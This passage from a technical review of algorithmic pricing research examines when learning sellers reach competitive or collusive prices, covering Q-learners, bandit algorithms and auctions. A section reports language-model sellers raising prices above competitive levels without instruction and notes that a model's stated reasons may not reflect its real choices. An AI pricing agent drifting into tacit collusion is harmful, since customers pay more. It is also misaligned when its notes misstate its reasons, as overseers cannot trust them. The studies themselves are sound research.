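The algorithms also have to stay unchanged for a very long time. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, confirm that monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium when firms discount the future heavily between revisions. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a discount factor of 0.5 between revisions means each firm can change its algorithm about once in 20 years. In their simulations, monopoly was the only outcome at a discount factor of 0.4, which corresponds to about 30 years. With five revisions a year, the discount factor is about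 0.99. At such high discount factors, many outcomes besides monopoly pricing are possible, including competitive prices.

Lamba and Zhuk still expect readable algorithms to encourage collusion. They find that if each firm chooses its new algorithm in response only to its rival's current one, and not to the whole history, at least one firm eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more, even when firms revise their algorithms often. But this result requires that firms can read each other's algorithms. The learners in the 2026 theorem see only their own payoffs, so they cannot reach high prices this way.

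## Settings in which learners converge and the information loses its value

At a Nash equilibrium, information about a rival is worth nothing. If two learners settle at one, whatever they gained from each other along the way becomes a smaller and smaller part of the record. Suppose two sellers play the same pure Nash equilibrium in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the rounds. If one of them had always charged its equilibrium price, its profit could have differed only in that share of rounds, so

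$$V_i\le\varepsilon h,$$

where $h$ is the gap between the largest and smallest possible profit. The sellers do have to settle at a single equilibrium. In the two-by-two game described earlier, players who spent half the rounds at one Nash equilibrium and half at another each gained 0.5 per round from information.

Learners do not reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, but in several standard models of markets they do.

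### Sellers who give up dominated prices

Nisan and Zerah proved convergence in the standard pricing model for two sellers with equal costs and quality. They ask little of the algorithms. Call action $a$ $\delta$-dominated up to round $t$ if some other action $a'$ paid more in all but a share $\delta$ of the rounds so far:

$$\bigl|\{s\le t:\; r^s_a\ge r^s_{a'}\}\bigr|\le\delta t.$$

A learner is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays dominated actions. Precisely, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that, against any opponent and in any long enough game, the learner plays $\delta$-dominated actions in at most an $\varepsilon$ fraction of the rounds on average.

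This condition is weaker than being mean-based. If one price earned 1 more than another in 60 per cent of rounds and 5 less in the rest, a mean-based learner would have to avoid the first price because its total is lower, but a domination-avoiding learner could keep charging it because neither price is nearly always worse.

When every player avoids dominated actions, one player dropping an action can lead another to drop one too. Suppose that $a'$ earns a learner more than $a$ against every action its rival still plays regularly. Then $a$ can do better only in the rare rounds when the rival plays something else, so $a$ becomes dominated in the learner's own record and the learner drops it. That may make one of the rival's actions dominated in turn. Nisan and Zerah proved that, in any finite game, such learners eventually almost never play an action that this repeated elimination removes.

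In the pricing model, elimination removes almost everything. Take the grid of fifteen prices from 1.43 to 1.99 used earlier, where the competitive price is about 1.473. The lowest price, 1.43, always earns less than 1.47. From the top, the elimination runs as follows:

| Highest price the rival might still charge | 1.99 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to that price | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

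Any price above the best reply in a column earns less than that reply against every price the rival might still charge, so both sellers drop it before the next column. In the end, only 1.47 remains. Nisan and Zerah do not work through this grid, but they proved that on any grid that covers the competitive price and has gaps of at most $g$, the share of rounds in which a seller charges within $2g$ of the competitive price approaches one.

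The last steps are slow because they depend on tiny differences in profit. If the rival charges 1.51, replying with 1.47 instead of 1.51 gains only about 0.02 per cent of the largest possible profit. But by then information has little value, as the earlier figures for nearby prices show.

Many algorithms qualify:

- all mean-based algorithms, restarted with ever longer horizons if they need to know the horizon in advance;
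- Multiplicative Weights with a falling learning rate, which is not mean-based;
- every algorithm with vanishing swap regret;
- any algorithm that runs a separate domination-avoiding copy for each of a finite number of situations, such as each day of the week or each price the rival charged last time.

Swap regret matters most here because the July 2026 theorem is about learners that optimise fully. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be the smallest difference between two unequal payoffs in the game. Suppose a learner often played $a$ at times when $a'$ had been better in nearly all rounds so far. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ would have gained at least $c$ in most of the rounds when it played $a$, and lost at most 1 in each of the exceptions. If the exceptions are rare enough, the learner has swap regret, so an algorithm whose swap regret vanishes cannot keep doing this. Two fully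 optimising sellers in this market therefore end up close to the competitive price, and on the grid above, at a Nash equilibrium, where information has no value.

### High prices with no external regret

Vanishing external regret alone does not guarantee this. In Nisan and Zerah's counterexample, there are no production costs and every customer has to buy from one of two sellers. At the competitive price of 2, each seller earns 1 per round. There is no finite monopoly price, since customers cannot leave.

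Suppose both sellers charge 10 in the same 1,000 rounds and 1,000 in another 10 rounds. They split the customers, so each earns 5,000 from each group of rounds, or 9.90 per round. The best fixed price is about 993, which wins nearly all the customers in the ten rounds when the rival charges 1,000 and almost none otherwise. It averages only 9.82 per round, so neither seller has external regret, although both earn almost ten times the competitive profit. Nisan and Zerah proved that the same construction works for any target price.

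Both sellers have large swap regret. In the rounds when a seller charged 10, charging about 8 instead would have raised its profit from 5 to about 7. Each seller also gains a little from information, about 0.08 per round, because its own price indicates which of the two prices its rival is charging.

Sellers would be unlikely to reach this pattern by accident. Kolumbus and Nisan describe how algorithms with vanishing external regret can reach such an outcome. Each follows a prearranged schedule as long as the other does, and switches to a standard learning algorithm if the other departs from it. This is a collusive plan, so the counterexample is weak evidence about ordinary algorithms such as Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which both reached competitive prices in Nisan and Zerah's simulations of the standard market.

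The convergence result does not cover Q-learning, which often settles on high prices in simulations, because Q-learning also counts future profits. It can learn that a price cut brings on a period of low profits, and so keep charging a price that earns less today than a lower one would. A domination-avoiding learner cannot do this, even if it takes past prices into account by keeping a separate copy of itself for each combination of them. Nisan and Zerah regard this lack of foresight as the main limitation of their result, since a sufficiently clever seller would look ahead.

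### First-price auctions

A similar elimination occurs in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Google's advertising exchange adopted this format in 2019. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies bidders who compete repeatedly for the same item, each of whom places a fixed value on it. Bids are whole numbers, and a random draw settles ties.

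Suppose two bidders both value the item at 4, and $P(b)$ is the share of past rounds in which the rival bid $b$. A bid of 0 would have averaged $2P(0)$, and a bid of 1 would have averaged $3P(0)+1.5P(1)$. The second is larger whenever the rival has sometimes bid 0 or 1, so both bidders learn to stop bidding 0. A bid of 2 then does better than a bid of 1 by the same reasoning. But if the rival always bids 2, a bid of 2 wins half the time at a profit of 2, and a bid of 3 always wins at a profit of 1. Both average 1, so the bidders can stop at 2 or go on to 3. If a third bidder also valued the item at 4, a bid of 2 would win only a third of the time, and everyone would move to 3.

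This argument works only for mean-based learners. Nisan and Zerah's theorem does not cover this case, because a bid of 1 is not strictly better than a bid of 0 in every round, since both lose to a bid of 2.

The outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value, $v$:

| Bidders with the highest value | Where mean-based bidders end up |
|---|---|
| Three or more | all of them bid $v-1$, a Nash equilibrium |
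| Two | both bid $v-1$ or both bid $v-2$ in almost every round, each a Nash equilibrium (only $v-1$ if a third bidder's value is $v-1$) |
| One | they may never settle at a Nash equilibrium |

Deng, Hu and colleagues ran a simple algorithm with two bidders who each value the item at 4. The algorithm usually makes the bid with the best average payoff so far and occasionally makes a random one. The bidders settled on a bid of 2 in 868 of 1,000 runs and on 3 in the other 132. With another algorithm, Multiplicative Weights, they settled on 3 every time. Information loses its value at either bid because each run stays at one equilibrium.

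If only one bidder has the highest value, play can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium and information can still be worthless. In one of the paper's examples, the values are 10, 7 and 7. All three bidders use Follow the Leader, and their bids cycle through (7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6) and (7, 1, 1) forever. The third combination is not a Nash equilibrium, since the first bidder could win with a lower bid. But the first bidder always bids 7 and earns 3, and no other fixed bid would have averaged more. The other two never win, and no bid below their value would have won. Nobody gains anything from information, so convergence to a Nash equilibrium, though sufficient to make information worthless, is not necessary.

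The price can be uncompetitive even when the information is worthless. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that, in second-price auctions between two Multiplicative Weights bidders with different values, the bidder with the higher value eventually always wins. In their simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, that bidder paid about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.5 under truthful bidding. The bidders had settled at a Nash equilibrium with low revenue for the auctioneer, and the low bidder had no reason to raise its losing bids.

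### Other markets and less feedback

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, extended the method to several models of price competition. They proved that mean-based learners in any finite game end up playing only actions that are a best reply to some belief about the other players, who are also assumed to play only such actions. These are exactly the actions that survive repeated elimination of dominated actions, including those dominated only by a mixed strategy. For sellers with identical costs and demand, only prices at or next to the Nash equilibrium remain. This result holds whether the cheapest seller wins every customer, demand falls linearly with price, or customers choose as in the standard model of customer choice.

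This theorem allows for several features of real markets. Sellers may see only the profit from the price they charged, that profit may be noisy, and sellers may enter the market at different times. The noise must be independent from round to round and have a constant average.

The theorem covers versions of the bandit form of Multiplicative Weights that are known to be mean-based, but these keep experimenting for so long that Bichler and colleagues call them impractical. They therefore tested faster algorithms that the theorem is not known to cover, in five two-seller markets with 21 prices each, two of them with unequal sellers. They ran each pairing ten times per market, for 250,000 rounds each time. Prices ended close to the Nash equilibrium in almost every case. The clear exception was when both sellers used the same version of Upper Confidence Bound, an algorithm that favours prices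 it has tried less often. Prices then usually ended well above the equilibrium, though results varied widely between runs. When only one seller used it, prices were competitive or nearly so. The effect was also much smaller with more than three sellers.

### Cooperating players who cannot talk

Research on players with a common goal offers a different test of whether information exchange is unavoidable. In a multi-player bandit problem, several players repeatedly choose among options whose average rewards they do not know. If two choose the same option in the same round, they collide and both get nothing. The usual application is radio devices sharing a set of channels. Regret measures how far the players' combined reward falls short of what they would earn under the best joint assignment, in which each player uses a different one of the best options.

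Players who could pool their results would learn faster, but the rules forbid messages. Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, get around this by using collisions as a code. The players first spread out over different options and work out an order among themselves. Each then waits for signals on its own option. To send a 1, the sender chooses the receiver's option and causes a collision. To send a 0, it stays on its own. A player who has tried an option 15 times and succeeded 11 times can report this in four rounds. Eleven is 1 + 2 + 8, with no 4, so the receiver gets two collisions, a quiet round and a third collision.

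The number of rounds needed to send a value grows only with the value's logarithm, so the players lose little reward. They do almost as well as if a central controller directed them. Boursier and Perchet pointed out errors in earlier proofs that this was impossible. They called their method a "hack" of the model because it relies on all players starting at the same moment.

It was natural to conclude that players need some such channel to do well. Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, showed that two players with three options do not. Call them Alice and Bob. Each estimates the three averages from their own experience, and their estimates differ slightly. They want to avoid the worst option and each other, so they might agree on this plan:

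| Worst option | Alice plays | Bob plays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

If Alice and Bob disagree about whether option 2 or option 3 is worst, they don't collide, because Bob plays 1 in both cases. If they disagree about whether option 1 or option 2 is worst, they don't collide either, because Alice plays 3 in both cases. But if Alice thinks option 3 is worst and Bob thinks option 1 is, they both play 2 and collide.

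The solution splits the cases where option 3 is worst into two parts. The players follow the table in one part. In the other, which borders the cases where option 1 is worst, they swap roles, so Alice plays 1 and Bob plays 2. A disagreement at that border is now harmless because Bob plays 2 on both sides.

The remaining problem is the line along which they swap options. They place a narrow buffer around it and swap in three steps. With Alice's option listed first, their choices go from (2, 1) to (3, 1), then to (3, 2), and finally to (1, 2). Only one player changes option at each step, so a small disagreement never makes them collide. Inside the buffer, one of them plays the worst option, which reduces their rewards. But they choose the line's position at random beforehand, so the true averages are probably far from it, and the buffer narrows as their estimates improve.

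Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended this to any number of players and options. With $m$ players and $K$ options, total expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$mK^{11/2}\sqrt{T\log T},$$

which grows with $T$ at close to the best possible rate. With probability at least $1-1/T$, the players never collide. Without collisions, nothing a player does affects what another player observes, so no information passes between them during the game.

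In this setting, learners can do nearly as well as possible without exchanging information. But they coordinate using a strategy agreed on beforehand and a public source of randomness, such as the weather. Bubeck and Budzinski did not know whether players could avoid both collisions and extra regret without shared randomness. Their method without it goes back to using collisions as signals, as does the method in *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021).

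Competing sellers are in a different position because their prices inevitably affect each other's sales, and agreeing on who charges what before the market opens would be the kind of explicit agreement that antitrust law targets. The players in this result follow a common plan in a stable environment and do not guarantee vanishing swap regret against arbitrary opponents, so the result does not contradict the July 2026 theorem.

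### Information that fades and information that lasts

The value of information is an average over the whole game, so it can approach zero in the long run even if the information mattered a great deal at first. Suppose a seller gains 5 per cent of its profit from information about its rival during the first 10,000 rounds, and nothing afterwards. After a million rounds its average gain is 0.05 per cent. But at one price change an hour, a million rounds take 114 years. The first 10,000 take about 14 months, and the product may be discontinued before they end.

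The convergence theorems mostly describe where learners end up and give little idea of how long they take. For auctions with three top bidders, Deng, Hu and colleagues prove only that the time grows at most exponentially with the value of the item, although their simulations converged much faster. They also cite work by Wu, Xu and Yao, who found games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies but in which many standard algorithms take exponentially long to converge.

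Time also explains how these results fit with the impossibility theorem, whose game can be solved by elimination. If two domination-avoiding learners kept playing any one of the theorem's games, they would reach its Nash equilibrium, (D, M), where information is worthless. They don't reach it in the theorem because the payoff gap shrinks as the horizon grows. Hartline and colleagues present their result as identifying games in which the same algorithms cannot have guarantees like those for auctions and pricing. That is right for a guarantee that must take effect within the given horizon, but not for a guarantee about a fixed game played indefinitely.

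All these theorems also assume that payoffs are stable. Deng, Hu and colleagues give the plausible example of a few large travel sites that bid for the same advertising slot many times a day. The assumption is less plausible for retail prices, because costs, seasons and product ranges change. After each change, the old totals are misleading and the sellers start adjusting again, so information about a rival may regain its value before the previous round of learning has finished. If a market changes often enough, that information might never lose its value.

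The third assumption is that elimination leaves few options, and a small change in the rules can make it false. With one item for sale, two mean-based bidders with equal values settle at a Nash equilibrium. With two advertising slots, the Multiplicative Weights bidders in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations never settled, and their bids kept moving together. This dependence reduced the auctioneer's share of the total value to 31 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the Nash equilibrium, so the bidders did slightly better than if they had bid independently. It lasted even though neither bidder could have gained much from information in the sense of $V_i$, since Multiplicative Weights hardly ever beats the best fixed bid.

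## Correlated learning and high prices

The bidders in the two-slot auction moved their bids together and gained little from it. In other simulations, learners that influence each other end up charging far more than the competitive price. High prices can arise in at least two ways, and the information that passes between learners matters differently in each. Sellers can learn to punish price cuts, which requires them to detect the cuts. They can also misjudge their own profits because they keep changing their prices at the same time as each other.

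### Learning to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested sellers that use Q-learning in the standard pricing model. Each seller keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$, where the situation is what both sellers charged in the most recent rounds. After charging $a$ and earning a profit of $\pi$, the seller revises that one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

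Here $s'$ is the situation that the new prices create, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. Q-learning takes future profits into account through the term with $s'$. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

The sellers learned to punish price cuts. Each cut set off a limited period of low prices, and then both sellers gradually returned to the old level. Prices settled somewhat below the monopoly price, and Nisan and Zerah report that the sellers typically gained about 70 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Nobody had instructed the algorithms to collude, and they exchanged no messages. The sellers still charged high prices when their costs differed or demand was random, and, to a lesser degree, when there were three or four sellers.

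A short punishment can deter a price cut in this market. A seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 gains about 0.07 in that round. If both sellers then charge the competitive price for one round, it earns about 0.11 less than it would at the monopoly price. The cut is therefore unprofitable if the seller values the next round's profit at more than about 65 per cent of the current round's.

By the formal definition, however, information has no value to sellers who collude in this way. Suppose both charge the monopoly price in every round. A seller who had always charged 1.66 while its rival still charged the monopoly price would have earned 0.41 per round instead of 0.34, so the value of information is about −0.07. The definition holds the rival's recorded behaviour fixed, so threats do not count as valuable information, even though they work only if each seller watches the other.

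Sellers can also learn to punish without seeing what their rivals do. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, put Q-learners in a market where firms choose how much to produce and demand varies at random. These algorithms reacted to the market price, whereas those in the first study reacted to rivals' prices. A low market price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand is weak. The algorithms learned to respond to low prices with price wars, which were harsh at first and then faded. Because the algorithms could not tell the two causes apart, weak demand also set off price wars.

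The learning is slow. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, there are 225 possible situations, so each seller's table has 3,375 entries, and the seller updates only one per round. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, behaviour took hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise. At one price change an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years, although the algorithms start to raise their prices much earlier.

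Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Economists reserve the word for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, not prices that are high because the sellers failed to find better ones. As an example, they cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners raised prices by restricting their output. The algorithms restricted it even more when they had no memory and did not look ahead. Those algorithms could not have been punishing each other, so something else must have kept their prices high.

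### Learners without memory

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, identified a mechanism that needs no memory. They studied Q-learners that keep one estimate for each action, whatever happened in the previous round. Two of them repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating corresponds to charging a high price and defecting to undercutting. In one version, a player's payoffs are:

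| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Defect | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Defecting always pays 0.2 more, so a player who understood the game would always defect. The Q-learners instead cooperate most of the time, in a cycle:

1. While both cooperate, each occasionally defects as an experiment and earns 3.8. Its estimate for defecting creeps up until it overtakes the estimate for cooperating.
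2. One player starts to defect regularly. The other's payoff drops to 1.8, and it soon defects too.
3. Both now earn 2 per round. They update the estimate for defecting in almost every round, so it falls quickly.
4. They hardly ever cooperate during this phase, so the estimate for cooperating stays close to its old value. Cooperating soon looks better again, and both return to it.

Neither player finds out how badly cooperating does against a defector, because both go back to cooperating at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players experiment independently, but their estimation errors become linked because each one's payoffs depend on what the other does.

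The cycle breaks down if the players experiment often enough. In the general version of the game, mutual cooperation pays $2g$, with $g$ between 1 and 2, and the table above uses $g=1.8$. Banchio and Mantegazza approximated the learning process in continuous time, assumed that both players start with the same estimates, and showed that cooperation can last only if the probability of a random experiment is below

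$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

This threshold is about 67 per cent for the game in the table, far more experimentation than anyone would normally choose. The main simulations use a rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, cooperation can survive if $g$ is above about 1.1. The cycles also appear in simulations where the players start with different estimates.

The problem arises because a player updates one estimate much faster than the other. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners that update all their estimates at the same rate learn to play a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. Telling a player after each round what the other action would have earned is enough to achieve this, because the player can then update both estimates every time. Giving rare experiments proportionally more weight, much as the bandit version of Multiplicative Weights does, also works.

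Spontaneous coupling arises because learners know too little about their own payoffs. The learners in the July 2026 theorem would avoid it because they have full feedback, meaning they see the payoff of every action they could have taken. The valuable information in the theorem arises even with this feedback.

### Price experiments that move together

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, found a related effect among sellers who ignore their rivals. Each of their two sellers uses the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which gives every price an index equal to its average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger for prices the seller has tried less often. The seller charges the price with the highest index. This method works very well for a monopolist, who is guaranteed to find the best price eventually.

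In the main simulations, two sellers with no costs chose among 91 prices for two million rounds. A seller that charged $p$ while its rival charged $p'$ sold $0.48-0.9p+0.6p'$ units, which makes the competitive price 0.4 and the monopoly price 0.8. Hansen and colleagues added random noise to the profits that the sellers observed, and recorded the prices in the last 1,000 rounds. These long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price when there was a lot of noise, and from the monopoly price when there was very little.

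A simplified version with only two prices shows why. A seller's profits, calculated from the same demand formula, are:

| | Rival charges 0.4 | Rival charges 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.8 | 0 | 0.192 |

Suppose the rival charges each price half the time, regardless of what the seller does. The seller then earns an average profit of 0.192 from charging 0.4 and 0.096 from charging 0.8, so it learns to charge 0.4. But when there is little noise, two identical algorithms see nearly the same profits, calculate nearly the same indices and try the same prices in the same rounds. The seller then observes a profit of 0.144 from charging 0.4 and 0.192 from charging 0.8, so the high price looks better. Noise prevents this mistake by making the two sellers' records differ.

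Hansen and colleagues also reanalysed price data from Amazon and found correlations consistent with their simulations. This is weak evidence, since shared costs and seasonal demand would also make prices move together.

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) examined how much the effect depends on the algorithm. Their players also repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, know nothing about the game or each other, and estimate each action's value by its average payoff so far. The outcome depends on how often both players take the same action in the same round, which the paper calls synchronicity. In the two-price example, suppose the rival matches the seller's price in a share $s$ of the rounds, whichever price the seller charges. Charging 0.8 then earns an average of $0.192s$, and charging 0.4 earns an average of $0.144s+0.240(1-s)$. The high price looks better when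 $s$ exceeds 5/6.

Douglas and colleagues proved that the long-run result depends on how much randomness the algorithms use:

| How both players choose actions | Do they end up at the high price? |
|---|---|
| The same deterministic rule, such as Upper Confidence Bound | always |
| With random experiments that die out over time | sometimes |
| With random experiments that continue forever | never |

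When the experiments die out, the same pair of algorithms can reach either outcome, depending on chance events early on. Adding a little randomness to a deterministic rule, for example to break ties, may not prevent high prices.

The last row of the table seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose Q-learners cooperate even though they never stop experimenting. The results probably differ because Q-learning gives each new payoff a fixed weight, whereas the learners in *The Illusion of Collusion* average all the payoffs from an action. The average for a rarely played action is based on few payoffs, so each new one changes it more. As a result, the learner updates its estimates for different actions at roughly the same speed, which Banchio and Mantegazza found prevents coupling.

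Sellers have an ordinary commercial reason to choose the algorithms that lead to high prices. A seller that never stops experimenting loses some profit in every period, while the deterministic algorithms are optimal in the long run for a seller without rivals. The results also fit the exception that Bichler and colleagues found for pairs of sellers that both use Upper Confidence Bound algorithms.

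### What happens when sellers cannot see each other's prices

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, found evidence that visible prices are not the problem, since hiding them did nearly the opposite of making markets more competitive. In their model, sellers repeatedly fit a straight-line demand curve to past data, choose the price that would maximise revenue in the next round, and add a small random amount to it as an experiment. "Informed" sellers include their rivals' prices in the demand equation, while "oblivious" sellers use only their own.

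When all sellers are informed, prices converge to the competitive level, provided that no seller winds down its experiments much faster than the others. When all are oblivious and gradually stop experimenting, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels, and sometimes outside that range. Take two sellers who each sell $2.5-p+0.4p'$ units on average. Wu and Zeevi's equations imply that, if the sellers behave alike, they settle at

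$$q=\frac{2.5}{1.6-0.4r},$$

where $r$ is how much the rival's price has tended to rise when the seller's own price rose by 1. If the two prices have moved independently, $r$ is 0 and the sellers settle at the competitive price of 1.56. If they have moved one for one, $r$ is 1 and the sellers settle at the monopoly price of 2.08. An oblivious seller whose rival raises prices at the same time loses few customers, and wrongly concludes that customers do not mind high prices.

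If oblivious sellers never stop experimenting, their independent experiments eventually reveal the true effect of their own prices, and the market becomes competitive. But in this market, random adjustments with a variance of 0.05, the smallest value in most of the paper's simulations of such sellers, would cost each seller about 2 per cent of its competitive revenue in every round. The proof requires experiments that are large relative to the sellers' influence on each other, although the simulations converged even when this condition was far from met.

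In mixed markets, informed sellers earn the competitive revenue and oblivious sellers earn less, so every seller has a reason to observe its rivals. Wu and Zeevi conclude that the high prices of oblivious sellers are better understood as "failures to learn" than as collusion.

This conclusion depends on sellers maximising only the next round's revenue. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues also observe their rivals' prices, but they take later rounds into account and use the information to punish price cuts. Visible prices can therefore help or harm customers, depending on how the sellers' algorithms use the information.

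Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested the effect of hidden prices in a randomised experiment with Q-learners. Four sellers competed in 16 two-seller markets for 8,000 rounds. In half of the 40 runs, each seller kept the same rival throughout, and in the other half the program reassigned rivals at random about every 50 rounds. The researchers also varied whether sellers could see their rivals' recent prices and whether they could send short messages, which proved useless. Each seller included a small language model, but the Q-learning table determined its prices almost entirely.

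Keeping the same rival raised profits by 0.27 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. When rivals' prices were hidden, sellers with a permanent rival earned the competitive profit plus 0.53 of that gap, compared with 0.23 for sellers with changing rivals. Sellers with a permanent rival charged 1.66 on average, above the competitive price of 1.47. Punishment for price cuts cannot explain these prices, because sellers could not see their rivals' cuts.

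Most of these sellers could have earned more by undercutting. In tests that started from different price histories, sellers with a permanent rival could have cut their price by about 0.09 and earned more immediately, with no response from the rival, in 80 per cent of cases. In the standard model, cutting the price from 1.66 to 1.57 raises a seller's profit from about 0.292 to 0.304.

Coupling would explain this, but the evidence for it is mixed. If coupling is the cause, reassigning rivals should make no difference when there are only two sellers, who must always meet each other, and it made none. The estimates of competing sellers should also grow similar. They did, but in a simpler version with hidden prices, about half of the similarity also appeared between sellers who had never met. Alternatively, a seller with several rivals may learn the best reply to their average behaviour, which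 is more competitive.

Other features of the experiment also complicate the result:

- Arslan and colleagues had registered the main comparison in advance, but not the separate analysis of hidden prices.
- Hiding prices also reduces the number of situations in a seller's table, so the hidden and visible conditions differ in more than what sellers can see.
- A seller with a permanent rival also has fewer rivals. In a simpler version of the experiment, one permanent rival raised profits by 0.23 and about three permanent rivals by only 0.05, so the number of rivals may matter more than how long they stay.
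- Random pricing would score 0.38 on the profit scale. Part of the effect therefore comes from sellers with changing rivals learning to charge less, as opposed to the others learning to charge more.
- When prices were visible, the difference had shrunk to a statistically uncertain 0.15 by the end of training. When they were hidden, it had grown to 0.52.

The experiment also raises a question about the usual test for punishment, in which researchers force one seller to cut its price and watch whether the other follows. A rival that was not punishing the cut would usually follow too, because the best reply to a lower price is usually a lower price. Where rivals could see the cut, Arslan and colleagues calculated that this ordinary reaction explained a third to a half of the apparent punishment in most conditions, and their test for additional punishment was inconclusive. A rival's price cut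 is therefore weak evidence of punishment by itself. This does not refute the earlier findings of Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers had far more time to learn.

### Language models that set prices

Language models start with knowledge about markets instead of learning everything by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) used them as sellers in the standard two-seller market. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the sellers were GPT-4 agents that played for 300 rounds and were told to maximise long-run profit. They could see a record of recent rounds and short notes they had written for themselves. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. How high prices went depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions, and the agents often mentioned in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. Lee warns that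 a model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its choice.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied what happens when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and made sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit. Average prices, relative to the competitive level, were:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
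|---|---|
| Two short-sighted sellers | about 0% |
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Limiting one seller's access to past prices removed about two thirds of the price increase. Keppo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a seller that cannot reliably detect price cuts cannot credibly threaten to punish them. In this experiment, information about rivals seems to support high prices, as it does for Q-learners with memory but not in Wu and Zeevi's market. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not identify how the models arrive at their prices.

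However, information cannot explain all the differences between language models. Lee put four sellers in the standard market and gave them the same instructions and a table of everyone's prices over the last 20 rounds. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. They captured 72 per cent with Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek. With GPT they captured none, because they raised their prices above the monopoly level and kept changing them. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

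When Lee mixed the models, Gemini usually led prices upward but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so the high prices did not depend on consistent punishment.

Keppo and colleagues note that language models are trained on textbook accounts of competition. Two models may therefore share expectations about pricing before the first round, much as Bubeck and Budzinski's cooperating players shared a plan. To the extent that they do, they can coordinate without learning much from each other's behaviour.

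Leaving a rival's price out of the instructions does not necessarily hide it either. In a further experiment by Arslan and colleagues, language models saw their own past sales but not their rivals' prices. Demand had no random component, so a seller's sales revealed its rival's price exactly. When sellers running a 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 model kept the same rival, their profit was higher by 0.38 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Two other families of models showed no such effect.

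### High prices without valuable information

The coupled sellers clearly depend on each other, but this dependence has negative value by the formal definition. When Hansen and colleagues' sellers settle at 0.8, each earns 0.192 per round. If one seller had charged 0.53 throughout and its rival's behaviour had not changed, it would have earned 0.256. The value of information is therefore −0.064, although both sellers are better off than at the competitive price, where each would earn 0.144.

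In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, the value of information cannot be positive, because defecting is always better and no signal about the other player could improve on defecting in every round. Even when the players' choices are almost perfectly correlated, each would have earned 0.2 more by defecting in any round in which it cooperated.

Valuable information can also occur without high prices. In the earlier example where seller A steers seller B, B gains from information if it optimises fully, yet customers then pay less on average than in the competitive equilibrium. Together with examples from earlier sections, this gives all four combinations:

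| Case | Value of information per round | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers settle at the competitive price | 0 | competitive |
| A charges 1 and later 3, and B optimises fully | 0.04 for B | customers pay 1.73 on average; the competitive price is 2 |
| Coupled sellers settle at 0.8 | −0.064 for each | twice the competitive price of 0.4 |
| Both sellers charge 10 in most rounds and 1,000 in the rest | 0.08 for each | at least five times the competitive price of 2 |

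High prices do not prove that learners have influenced each other, either. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) compared several simulated markets with prices above the competitive level. In two markets with low demand, the bidders showed signs of punishing deviations. But they kept bidding high even when the researchers made them short-sighted, so the limits of the electricity network must also have given them market power. In a market with medium demand and large cost differences, prices were high without any sign of punishment, and market power was the more plausible explanation.

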